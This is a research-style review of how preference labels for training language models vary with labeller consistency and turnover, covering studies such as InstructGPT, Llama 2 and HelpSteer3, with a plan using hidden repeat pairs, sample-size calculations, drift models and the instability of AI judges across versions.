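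Raters' tastes can also change during the work. One of these annotators reported becoming more sensitive to the wording, and found 11.5% of uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set. The two sets contained different sentences, which may explain part of the increase.

### Whether a label records a settled view

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels do not express a preference. They draw on survey research by Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. People may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, they form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

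The researchers looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of identical answers to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real view | 25 | A reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 from the same person |
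| View formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply about people who lead insurrections received 63 and 85 |

The 25 cases raise doubts about preference labels, but they don't show that 57%, or any other share, of labels are empty. The researchers selected cases with large changes and inferred what kind of view people held partly from the content of the prompt. Most importantly, people scored single answers. Someone who gives the same greeting 10 one day and 100 another may have used the scale differently each time, and that difference could cancel in a choice between two greetings.

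Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They object to treating that person like someone with no view. They also argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

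They also argue that inconsistency does not average out. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, selecting raters for consistency may also change the standard their labels reflect.

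In Wu's study, fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and 91% of the time they did not object. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for being "specific and accurate", although it contained errors.

This shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't show that their original choice was random. They saw only one answer on the explanation page and may have forgotten the details of the other. Someone could miss the swap and still make the original choice again three days later. Repeating the comparison tests more directly whether the preference is stable.

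### The baseline for judging replacement

Measuring the effect of turnover requires knowing how often the original labellers match their own earlier choices and each other's. Suppose new labellers match 69% of old labels, the original labellers match 76% of their own, and two people from the original group match each other 70% of the time. Replacement would then account for one percentage point of the disagreement, and ordinary differences between individuals for six. In a real example, Wu's participants matched 56% of a public dataset's existing labels, but the dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time.

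The direction of the changes also needs a baseline. In the two-cohort example, the share of labels for the long answer rises from 45% to 57% when newcomers take over. Suppose some of the original labellers judge the same pairs again at that time and pick the long answer 52% of the time. About seven of the twelve points would then come from a change that also affected the original group, and the other five from replacing its members.

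Labellers can repeat every one of their own choices and still disagree with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of people who understand "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. If turnover replaces one kind of labeller with another, the reward model will learn a different meaning of "helpful", even if the repeat rate is high.

### A hypothesis about strain shared by many labellers

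Changes that push many labellers in the same direction are the hardest to average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long periods of stressful work could cause such a change by leading people to prefer answers that acknowledge and validate feelings immediately and are slow to move on to advice. This would increase the weight on that style in the formula for choices, so the effect would not cancel.

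They illustrate the effect with invented numbers. If 20% of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, that answer's overall share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, and the reward model scores the validating answer 0.12 logits higher than the other.

Training the language model could enlarge this small advantage. In an idealised version of RLHF, a gap of Δr in the reward multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer by

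e^(Δr / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the model too much. If λ is 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 makes the odds about 3.3 times as high. Real training may behave differently, and nobody has measured the size of the original shift.

The evidence that data work can cause lasting strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. If their hypothesis is right, turnover could temporarily reduce the shift in preferences by bringing in people without the same exposure, but these newcomers would develop the same preferences if working conditions didn't change. A repeat test might miss the problem, because someone under strain on both occasions could choose consistently.

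The researchers' most direct prediction is that the more distressing material a labeller has seen, the more they prefer validating answers. Testing this requires records of each person's work and choices, which AI companies do not publish. If a labeller's choices stayed stable after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. The other predictions concern the finished models. For example, the validating style should be strongest in replies to people in distress and weak in replies to factual questions.

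The researchers plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B, to check whether software can measure this style reliably. The pilot cannot show whether strain changes people's choices, and the newly generated preference data for that model came from GPT-4o, not human labellers. To show that strain is the cause, an experiment would have to compare people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions, which they say would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

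## Preference labels for training language models: what happens with new labellers

A reward model may predict the choices of new labellers less accurately than those of the people who supplied its labels. The clearest public test comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found only a small loss of accuracy with new labellers, but the new and old labellers belonged to the same project.

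### OpenAI's tests with held-out labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It chose people who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings of answers agreed with the researchers'. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so a single prompt can add 36 comparisons that reflect one person's taste. To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons.

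Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups to test whether the reward model had merely learned individual quirks. They trained five models, each on the choices of four groups, and tested each model on the group left out. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labellers in the group left out. Guessing would give 50%, so about seven eighths of the improvement over chance carried over to new labellers.

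The researchers give margins of 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points for the two figures. If these are standard errors, the true gap is probably between 1 and 5 points.

The model's 72.4% accuracy is hard to judge because the best possible accuracy is uncertain. The original labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their disagreements were purely random, the best possible model would predict between 72.6% and 83.6% of their choices. It would reach 72.6% if every pair of answers were either obvious or a toss-up, and 83.6% if all pairs were equally hard.

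Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of labellers who supplied no training data. They came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. These labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened labellers did. The two groups may have judged different pairs, and people agree more when one answer is clearly better, so the difference doesn't show that screening made people less consistent. The rates also don't measure whether the two groups agree with each other. Agreement within each group would be perfect if everyone in one group preferred short answers and everyone in the other preferred long ones.

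The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the people who supplied the labels. It is weaker evidence about close comparisons, because InstructGPT was so far ahead. The largest version won 85% of the time, a lead of 1.7 logits. Labellers who liked its style 0.5 logits less would still choose it 77% of the time, but the same difference in taste would turn an even split between two answers into 38–62.

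### Why a later cohort could differ more

Five groups split from one team differ in little except their members. All five had passed the same screening and asked the same researchers questions in a shared chat room. Any taste the whole team had in common was in the training data, whichever group the researchers left out.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* estimated that the weight its participants put on length had a standard deviation of 0.17. If a team of 40 labellers with the same spread is split at random, the average weight in a group of eight typically differs from that of the other 32 by about 0.07. A later cohort from another source might, for example, put 0.17 more weight on length on average, about two and a half times the chance difference. With 100 times as many people in each group, the chance difference would shrink to about 0.007, but the difference between the sources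 would still be 0.17.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how large such differences usually are. In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) at Meta report that the choice of platform or vendor could make a marked difference to how well the trained model performed. But that finding was about people who wrote example answers, and differences in skill probably show more in writing answers than in choosing between them. Recruitment can matter even over a few days, since the people Wegmann and colleagues hired later in one week passed fewer checks than those hired first.

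Average accuracy can also hide changes in labellers' preferences. Suppose the original labellers split 55–45 on some pairs, and a new cohort splits 43–57 on the same pairs but otherwise chooses as the first one did. A reward model that has learned the first cohort's choices will be right on 55% of these pairs with the old labellers and 43% with the new ones. Its overall accuracy could therefore fall by only 2.8 points, as it did in OpenAI's test, even if the new labellers leaned the other way on 23% of all pairs.

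### What changed from batch to batch

It is hard to measure the effect of new labellers by comparing labels from different months of a project, because other things may have changed too. In the three best-documented early projects, prompts, models and instructions could all vary while the developers were collecting labels, and in at least two of them the labellers also changed.

| | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Meta's Llama 2 |
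|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Mostly customers, some labellers | The labellers | The labellers |
| Models that wrote the answers | Mostly models trained on examples, some trained with RLHF | Three types, with roughly weekly updates in the last phase | The newest versions in each round |
| Instructions | Revised during the project | Largely left to the labellers' intuition | Separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety |
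| Labellers | About 40, chosen by a test | Changed during the project | More joined over time |

OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeller might therefore choose a useful answer containing an error under the first instruction and reject it under the second, even if their own preferences hadn't changed.

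For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic began with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. They kept the workers who held the most sophisticated and varied conversations with the models, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not base the selection on which responses the workers preferred, and later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

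On these figures, each of the 20 workers supplied about 4% of the labels on average. If 20 similar people replaced them all, chance alone would typically shift the dataset's average taste by about a quarter of the standard deviation between individuals. The prompts would change too, because the workers wrote their own. A worker who asked about recipes might be replaced by one who asks about tax or football.

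Bai and colleagues warn that their group of workers changed and that its quality probably improved. This complicates one of their main experiments, in which they retrained the models on fresh labels about once a week for five weeks, because improved label quality could account for part of any gain.

They ran into the same difficulty when they compared several models and found the scores closer together than in an earlier experiment. They thought the main cause was a change in how the models generated text, but they also considered that the workers might be different people, or that the workers' expectations might have changed after weeks of talking to better models.

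Meta collected preference labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches, covering over 1.4 million comparisons. It needed new labels for each version of the model because a reward model trained on older answers can quickly become less accurate on newer ones. As the project went on, more labellers joined, existing labellers gained experience, and labellers more often said they were unsure which answer was better.

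Better models are one likely reason for the extra uncertainty, since two good answers are hard to tell apart. More cautious labellers would have the same effect. Suppose one answer is better by 1 logit and labellers say "unsure" unless they see a difference of at least 0.5 logits. They will say "unsure" about 20% of the time. This rises to 23% if the gap between the answers shrinks to 0.5 logits, or if the gap stays the same but labellers need to see a difference of 0.6 logits before choosing. So we can't tell from the share of unsure labels whether the answers are closer in quality or the labellers are more cautious.

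A change in reward model accuracy is just as ambiguous. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test. Its helpfulness model predicted 80.7% of choices when the labeller called one answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% when the labeller was unsure. If 10% of a batch's labels moved from the first category to the second, accuracy would fall by 2.6 points. Improvements in the models whose answers are being compared could cause that entire fall, which is nearly as large as the gap OpenAI found between familiar and new labellers.

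Later projects are harder to study. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers have made public, describes how Meta used its preference data for Llama 2 but reports finding no such information in the company's follow-up papers.

### What newer public data contain

As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the more widely used preference datasets lack repeated items or dates. Analysts therefore can't use them to study how labels change when the labelling staff changes.

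PRISM links ratings to the people who gave them, so it can be used to study individual consistency. In 136 of 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, about a fifth, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Sizeable changes can therefore appear without any turnover among labellers. In PluriHarms, the other dataset studied, people's demographic and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency, so a developer probably can't find consistent replacement labellers just by hiring people with a particular background.

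*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger recent datasets, in which three to five people judged each of more than 40,000 pairs for the chip company Nvidia. Over 6,400 labellers took part, with an average of at most 19 published labels each. Losing one of them would hardly matter, unlike losing one of Anthropic's 20 prolific labellers.

The examples on the web page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset show up to three scores for each pair of responses, each with a short reason, but no date or labeller identity. An analyst can see that people disagreed about a pair but can't tell whether the same person gave unusual scores on different pairs. Having several labels on a pair also only allows comparisons between the people who judged it. If they all worked in the same month, their labels on that pair can't be used to compare that month's labelling with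 the next month's.

The published scores also overstate how much the labellers agreed. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed best for each pair and dropped pairs where even these were far apart. They acknowledge that this helped to produce the high agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89. If five people only had to choose between two responses, at least three would always agree, so the three retained labels would match perfectly even if everyone chose at random.

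The dataset gives limited evidence of how labels might differ with another workforce. Scale AI supplied the labellers for general, scientific and coding prompts, and a company called Translated supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. On a scale from −3 to 3, the combined scores from Scale AI's labellers were mostly near −2 or 2, meaning that one answer was "better", while those from Translated's labellers were mostly near 0.

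Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection called ShareGPT. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT but received strong scores, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. However, coding responses may have received strong scores because code either works or fails. To separate the effect of the vendor from that of the prompts, both vendors' labellers would have to judge some of the same pairs.

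Habits like these need not change which answer a labeller chooses, but they can still affect a reward model. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues used the strength of each preference in training, with the penalty

−ln[1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m))]

The margin, m, is larger when the labeller says the chosen answer is much better. If the chosen answer's score is already higher by 1, the penalty is 0.31 with a margin of 0 and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the larger margin makes training push the two scores further apart. If cautious labellers replace emphatic ones who would have made the same choices, the reward model will learn smaller differences between scores. Asking how strong a preference is therefore brings back some of the differences between raters that a simple choice removes.

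### Reported replacements of data workers

AI companies and their suppliers sometimes change large parts of their workforce at once. In April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama laid off more than 1,000 workers in Kenya after Meta ended its contract there, according to *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026). They did data work for Meta's AI systems, including its camera glasses, but it is unclear whether any of them compared chatbot answers.

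Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, suddenly dismissed thousands of labellers in 2025. It then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay, according to Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*. A mass dismissal therefore doesn't always bring in new labellers. If only some accept the lower pay, the group will have changed through selection, and those who return may also put in less effort.

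凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes how quickly such work can start and stop. A woman identified as Katya joined several hundred people on a Mercor project that paused after two days and was then cancelled. Her next job at Mercor was rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, and the introductory call began 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

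Many labellers' labels can also change at once without anyone leaving. According to Tangermann, a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI answers. If many labellers secretly relied on the same chatbot, their labels would reflect its ratings. An update to the chatbot could then shift all their labels on the same day, while records of who made each label would show no turnover.

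No public study appears to have followed preference labels through a mass replacement of labellers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk come closest, but their hypothesis is untested and concerns changes in the same people. The best available evidence on the effect of replacing labellers is therefore OpenAI's test within one project and research on examiners.

### How far the exam findings apply

Examiners and paid labellers work under different conditions, though labelling projects also differ a great deal from one another.

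| | Examiners | Preference labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Practise on samples with agreed marks | Anything from a screening test and detailed guidelines to a short call |
| Supervision | Senior examiners re-mark some of their work | Researchers answer questions, or software tracks time and attendance |
| Contact with colleagues | Often train and discuss samples together | A shared chat room in some projects, little contact in others |
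| Tenure | Often several years, over 20 for some | From days to months in many projects |
| Checks | Hidden answers with fixed marks, or old answers scored again | Tests before hiring, spot-checks, or removal of unusual labels |

The encouraging findings about new examiners apply less to labellers because their training is different. Attali's trainees had correct scores to learn from, but labellers often have none, and Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" meant. Exam research is more relevant to Nvidia's project, which was closer to an exam. Its labellers scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several criteria with written descriptions, and the guidelines tied the strength of a preference to the difference in overall scores.

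When exam boards find that a group's average standard has hardly moved, a senior examiner has usually been reviewing the group's marks. Arends reports that two separate systems tracked one Sama worker's attendance, breaks and productivity. Such software can detect when someone stops working, but not when their taste changes. The exam evidence of stability therefore applies less to labellers whose managers see only their hours.

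Evidence that supervisors can pull a whole team in one direction applies more where a few people answer everyone's questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained InstructGPT partly on their own preferences, because they wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room. A new research lead could change the labels in such a project even if every labeller stayed.

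The effect of turnover depends partly on how much labellers talk to one another. A large intake could disrupt a group's shared understanding only if the group has one. That may be true of OpenAI's contractors, who worked closely with the researchers and shared a chat room, and of Anthropic's selected workers, who had a similar channel. It is less likely to be true of thousands of people who never meet. Newcomers to such a workforce can still change its mix of tastes, but they are less likely to unsettle the labellers who stay.

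Findings about slow drift, such as raters becoming more lenient over ten years, apply less to labellers who stay only a few weeks, while findings about turnover apply more. In the English exam, raters' past records became less useful when few raters returned, and such records would be no use to a developer that replaced all its labellers. But the exams kept at least some experienced raters from one round to the next, so we can't tell from them how large the effect of a complete replacement would be.

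The weaker checks on labellers are another reason to be cautious about the exam evidence of stability. Anthropic's researchers spot-checked how well people wrote. Unlike hidden answers, this would not reveal that a newcomer uses a different standard. Removing unusual labels, as Nvidia did, compares people only with their current colleagues, and can even enlarge the effect of turnover. Suppose old and new labellers always choose opposite sides, five people judge each pair, and the developer keeps three labels that agree. If newcomers are 40% of the workforce, their choice is published for 32% of pairs. If they grow to 60%, it is published for 68%. Their share of the workforce has risen by 20 percentage points and their share of the published labels by 36, even though the retained labels agree perfectly both times.

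## How to detect and limit shifts when most items get one label

Developers who collect only one label for most pairs can still find out whether a change of labellers has changed the labels. They need good records and a small set of pairs that many people judge. The plan below combines methods that exam boards and annotation researchers have mostly used separately.

### A collection plan

| Step | Reason |
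|---|---|
| Record who made each label, when, and under which version of the instructions | Separates a change of people from a change of rules |
| Hide the same pairs among every cohort's ordinary work | Shows whether choices change when the answers do not |
| Have old and new labellers work side by side for some weeks | Separates the effect of replacement from anything that affects everyone in those weeks |
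| Replace labellers in stages | Keeps experienced people in the team, so that each intake can be compared with them |
| Assign pairs at random, in random order | Stops one group from getting the harder prompts or the newer models |

The records should also include which side of the screen each answer was on, how long the labeller took, and any labels the developer later discards. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because they were incomplete or came from people who failed attention checks or behaved oddly. Filtering like this can hide a change of cohort. If a rule removes 5% of the old labellers' work and 25% of the newcomers', the remaining labels may look alike even though the two groups differ.

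Attention checks can't replace the hidden pairs. Nine image labellers in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* passed the official checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The researchers could detect the drop only because every image had a correct answer.

Random order protects comparisons between groups of items better than comparisons over time. The annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* saw sentences from different groups of papers in random order, so a shift in an annotator's standard would affect every group alike. Similarly, a developer who mixes two models' answers in each week's work can compare the models fairly while the labellers drift, but comparing January's labels with June's is still risky.

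If the whole team changes on one day, the developer can't separate the effect of the new people from the effect of anything else that changed that day. Replacing a quarter of the team each month avoids this, especially if the developer picks at random which recruits start first. It also lets the developer compare newcomers with labellers who are staying, which is better than comparing them with people who know they are about to leave and may work carelessly.

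### How many labels the comparison needs

Suppose the old cohort chose the longer answer 60% of the time on the hidden pairs, and the developer wants to notice if the new cohort does so only 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, each cohort needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

independent labels. But labels from the same person are not independent, because someone who likes long answers will choose them again and again. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, which multiplies the sample by

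1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person. With 50 labels each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so each cohort needs about 3,030 labels from 61 people.

Even a correlation of 0.02 means that about a third of labellers would choose the longer answer less than 53% or more than 67% of the time. The table shows how the requirements change with other values.

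| Labels per person | People per cohort, correlation 0.02 | Labels per cohort, correlation 0.02 | People per cohort, correlation 0.05 | Labels per cohort, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181 | 1,810 | 222 | 2,220 |
| 50 | 61 | 3,030 | 106 | 5,280 |
| 200 | 39 | 7,620 | 84 | 16,750 |

Extra labels from the same people soon stop helping. At a correlation of 0.02, a cohort needs at least 31 people, however many labels each person gives. In a small panel, a single person can change the result substantially. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third on their combined ratings, but first without one of the annotators and last without another.

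The true correlation may well be higher than 0.02. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) had 10,345 people rate both an AI-written and a human-written note on the same post on X, with an average of about two comparisons per person. After allowing for correlation within raters, it reported a standard error of 0.035 for the AI notes' advantage. If the roughly 6,400 comparisons without a tie had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.025, so the sample gave about as much information as an independent sample half its size. A developer should estimate the correlation from its own first batch before settling on a number.

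Recruiting 61 people may be harder than paying them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a labelling project with fewer than 20 trained annotators that took about nine months and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At those prices, 3,030 labels would cost about $300 to $2,100.

If a developer only wants to know whether a new team of 20 labels differently from the 20 people it replaced, about 1,530 labels from each team, or 77 per person, are enough. This is because both teams are complete groups, not samples of a larger one. But if the developer wants to know whether the next 20 people from the same supplier will also differ, the calculation must include all the variation between people. By comparing two teams of 20 with 50 labels per person, the developer could then reliably detect only a difference of about 9 percentage points or more.

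Many studies are too small to detect a change of five points. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories from pairs of language models, with 140 votes per pair. The researchers calculated that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 18 points between two pairs. In the study of annoying wording, the annotator whose rate rose by 4.4 points between batches changed two of 80 repeated labels to "annoying" and none the other way. A rise of that size would change only three or four labels in 80, so the repeats could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

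### Is a second label better spent on a new pair?

The hidden pairs are there to reveal a shift, not to make the label on any one pair more precise. They are useful for this even though a developer might prefer to use every label on a new pair. The reason for that preference would be that when researchers want to rank translation systems, one rating on each of many documents usually works better than two ratings on half as many.

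Suppose a project collects 100,000 labels and uses 3,030 from each of two cohorts on hidden pairs, about 6% of the total. Using those labels on new pairs instead would reduce the random error in the results by about 3%, but it would not correct for a preference that the whole new cohort shares. The labels on hidden pairs can still be used for training, so the project loses the equivalent of less than 6% of its labels.

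While old and new labellers work side by side, the software can assign new pairs at random so that both groups get comparable work. The developer can then compare their ordinary labels without having any pair judged twice. If the two groups work in different months, the prompts and the models will have changed in between, so the developer needs both groups to judge some of the same pairs.

The shared set still has to be large enough to detect a shift. Each of the six annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) judged ten ordinary items and two that everyone shared. The resulting 12 shared labels could reveal only a very large difference.

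### Choosing and renewing the hidden pairs

Pairs with an obvious winner reveal little about changes in taste. A shift of about 0.2 logits lowers the share of labels for the favored item from 60% to 55% in a close pair, but only from 95% to 94% in a pair with an obvious winner. Detecting the shift would take about 7,200 independent labels per cohort with the obvious pairs, compared with 1,530 with the close ones. The developer should therefore include many close pairs, even though people repeat those choices less reliably.

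Selecting close pairs by their old labels can create false drift, just as an uneven selection of old exam answers can. To avoid this, the developer can choose the pairs using pilot labels, then have the same cohort label them again and use the new labels as the baseline.

The chance of detecting a shift depends on the number of pairs as well as the number of labels, because a new cohort may differ a lot on some pairs and hardly at all on others. Suppose the size of the shift varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points. If all 61 people judge the same 50 pairs, the chance of detecting an average shift of five points across pairs of this kind falls from 80% to about 60%. If each person instead judges a random 50 pairs from a pool of 500, the chance is about 78%.

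A large pool also makes leaks less likely. Labellers may recognise hidden pairs or discuss them, especially if they share a chat room, and newcomers who learn what the old team chose will seem to agree with it. To check for this, the developer could have the first cohort label 1,000 pairs, then use a random half and keep the rest in reserve. If later labellers match the old choices much more often on the pairs in use than on the reserve, the pairs in use have probably leaked.

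Hidden pairs also go out of date. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while Meta was collecting preference labels for prompts with images, it updated the pool of models used to generate answers every week. After a few months, old pairs may stand out because they contain mistakes that newer models no longer make. Labellers might also agree about those mistakes but disagree about current answers.

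The developer can replace some of the pairs in each round but should keep some of the originals throughout, as with old exam answers. In the example, the standard error of a comparison between two cohorts is about 1.8 points. If the developer compares each round only with the one before, the standard error of the total change over five rounds grows to about 4 points.

### When newcomers really do disagree

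Once the developer has found a difference, they can train the newcomers to choose as the old team did. This makes sense if the newcomers misunderstood the instructions, but if they simply have different preferences, it removes a real difference of opinion from the data.

Annotators can have strong and opposite preferences. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared human-written scientific texts with versions revised by a language model. Some annotators clearly favoured the human versions for trustworthiness and authenticity, while others strongly preferred the revised ones. Making them agree on one answer would have made the labels more consistent but less informative.

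Using the hidden pairs as training examples would also ruin them, because new raters would learn the expected answers and repeat them even when they disagreed. It is safer to explain the instructions with separate examples.

A developer can limit the effect of turnover, without changing anyone's choices, by fixing how much each group counts. Suppose two groups of labellers with different tastes supplied 60% and 40% of the labels last year, and this year the shares are reversed. Weighting each label from the first group by 1.5 and each label from the second by 0.67 restores last year's balance. This reduces precision, so 100,000 labels weighted this way are about as precise as 86,000 weighted equally. The developer still has to decide whether last year's balance was a good one, because no statistical method can settle that.

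### Correcting the labels with a statistical model

Exam boards that rescore old answers can also use the results to correct the new scores. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), the difference between the old and new raters' average scores sets the size of the correction. The aim is only to make the two groups' scores comparable, so it usually doesn't matter which group scored more accurately.

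A choice between two answers has no score to adjust, so the analyst has to add terms for whatever differs between labellers, such as a personal weight on length, and then train the reward model with everyone's weight set to the same value. These weights are fairly easy to estimate for each cohort, but not for each person. With 50 labels per person and a correlation of 0.02, about half of the variation in labellers' estimated tastes would be chance.

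Analysts can also estimate each labeller's discrimination, written here as α:

log odds of choosing A = α × [r(A) − r(B)]

A negative α describes someone who systematically picks the worse answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing the sign of every α and every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the analyst can't tell from the data whether the model gives higher scores to good answers or bad ones. To find out, the analyst needs some pairs with a known better answer or has to assume that most labellers are reliable.

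Labeller identities matter here because anonymous choices can hide a split. Suppose each of three answers beats each of the others half the time. All the labellers may be choosing at random, or half may rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal the distribution of labellers' preferences, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. In this example, rankings would show the split because only two of the six possible orders would appear. Linking each labeller's three choices would also show it.

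Response times may help show how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, most choices favour A, but the average preference may favour B. The researchers prove that response times can be used to recover this average under their model, and they tested the method on simulated data and on choices between rewards received at different times. The method may work less well for labelling chatbot answers, because raters spend much of their time reading.

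Some models also follow changes over time. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links each rater's severity to its previous value:

severity in this period = severity in the last period + a random change

The model estimates the typical size of the change separately for each rater, so this estimate also measures how much that rater drifts. In simulations where two raters marked each essay, the typical error in the severity estimates was 0.28 on the model's scale, compared with 0.40 when the model treated every period separately. Uto then had ten raters mark 134 essays over four days and asked five others to distort their marking in set ways. Uto told one of the five to become much stricter from day to day, and the model's estimates showed that change.

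Uto's model needs many essays per rater in each period and, in these tests, at least two raters per essay. When data were scarce, the results depended heavily on how much drift the analyst assumed. Assuming little drift flattened real changes, and assuming a lot made steady raters appear to drift. A rater's severity also cancels out in a choice between two answers, so a developer would have to model drift in something that doesn't cancel, such as the weight a labeller gives to length. If most pairs get only one label, the hidden pairs would have to supply most of the links between labellers.

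The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* allows for other kinds of change. It assumes that each rater's average severity is constant, but that a score can depend on the quality of the previous item and the group's discrimination can change as the work goes on. When 100 people each rated ten smells, discrimination rose from 14% below average at the first smell to 10% above it around the eighth or ninth. In simulations with such effects, the model's estimates of quality had 15% to 19% less error than those of a version that omits them. When the effects were absent, it did slightly worse than that version.

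This model needs a record of the order in which each person worked, several scores for each item, and links between raters. It is designed for scores on an ordered scale, so it can't be applied directly to single choices between two answers.

### An AI judge as the fixed reference

An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, might seem to avoid all these difficulties because it doesn't resign or get tired and can label every pair at low cost. A developer could compare each cohort's labels with the judge's and treat any change in agreement as a change in the people. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* proposes a similar role for an automated scorer in exams.

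The plan works only if the judge stays the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this in an audit with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. Twelve AI judges from four providers were each meant to score 2,377 essays three times, but one became unavailable partway through. Of these essays, 1,400 were in English and 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000.

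On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient AI judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below. The judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation did not reveal the difference in severity. On the English essays, the two trained people who scored each set differed by 1% of the scale or less on average. The AI judges' severities varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters' did.

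Sunkavalli also compared successive versions of the judges on the Portuguese essays.

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could explain. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so a developer can't predict the direction of a change from the previous one. There may still be a pattern across models, since the more capable of the 33 language models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested as raters of hateful comments tended to be stricter.

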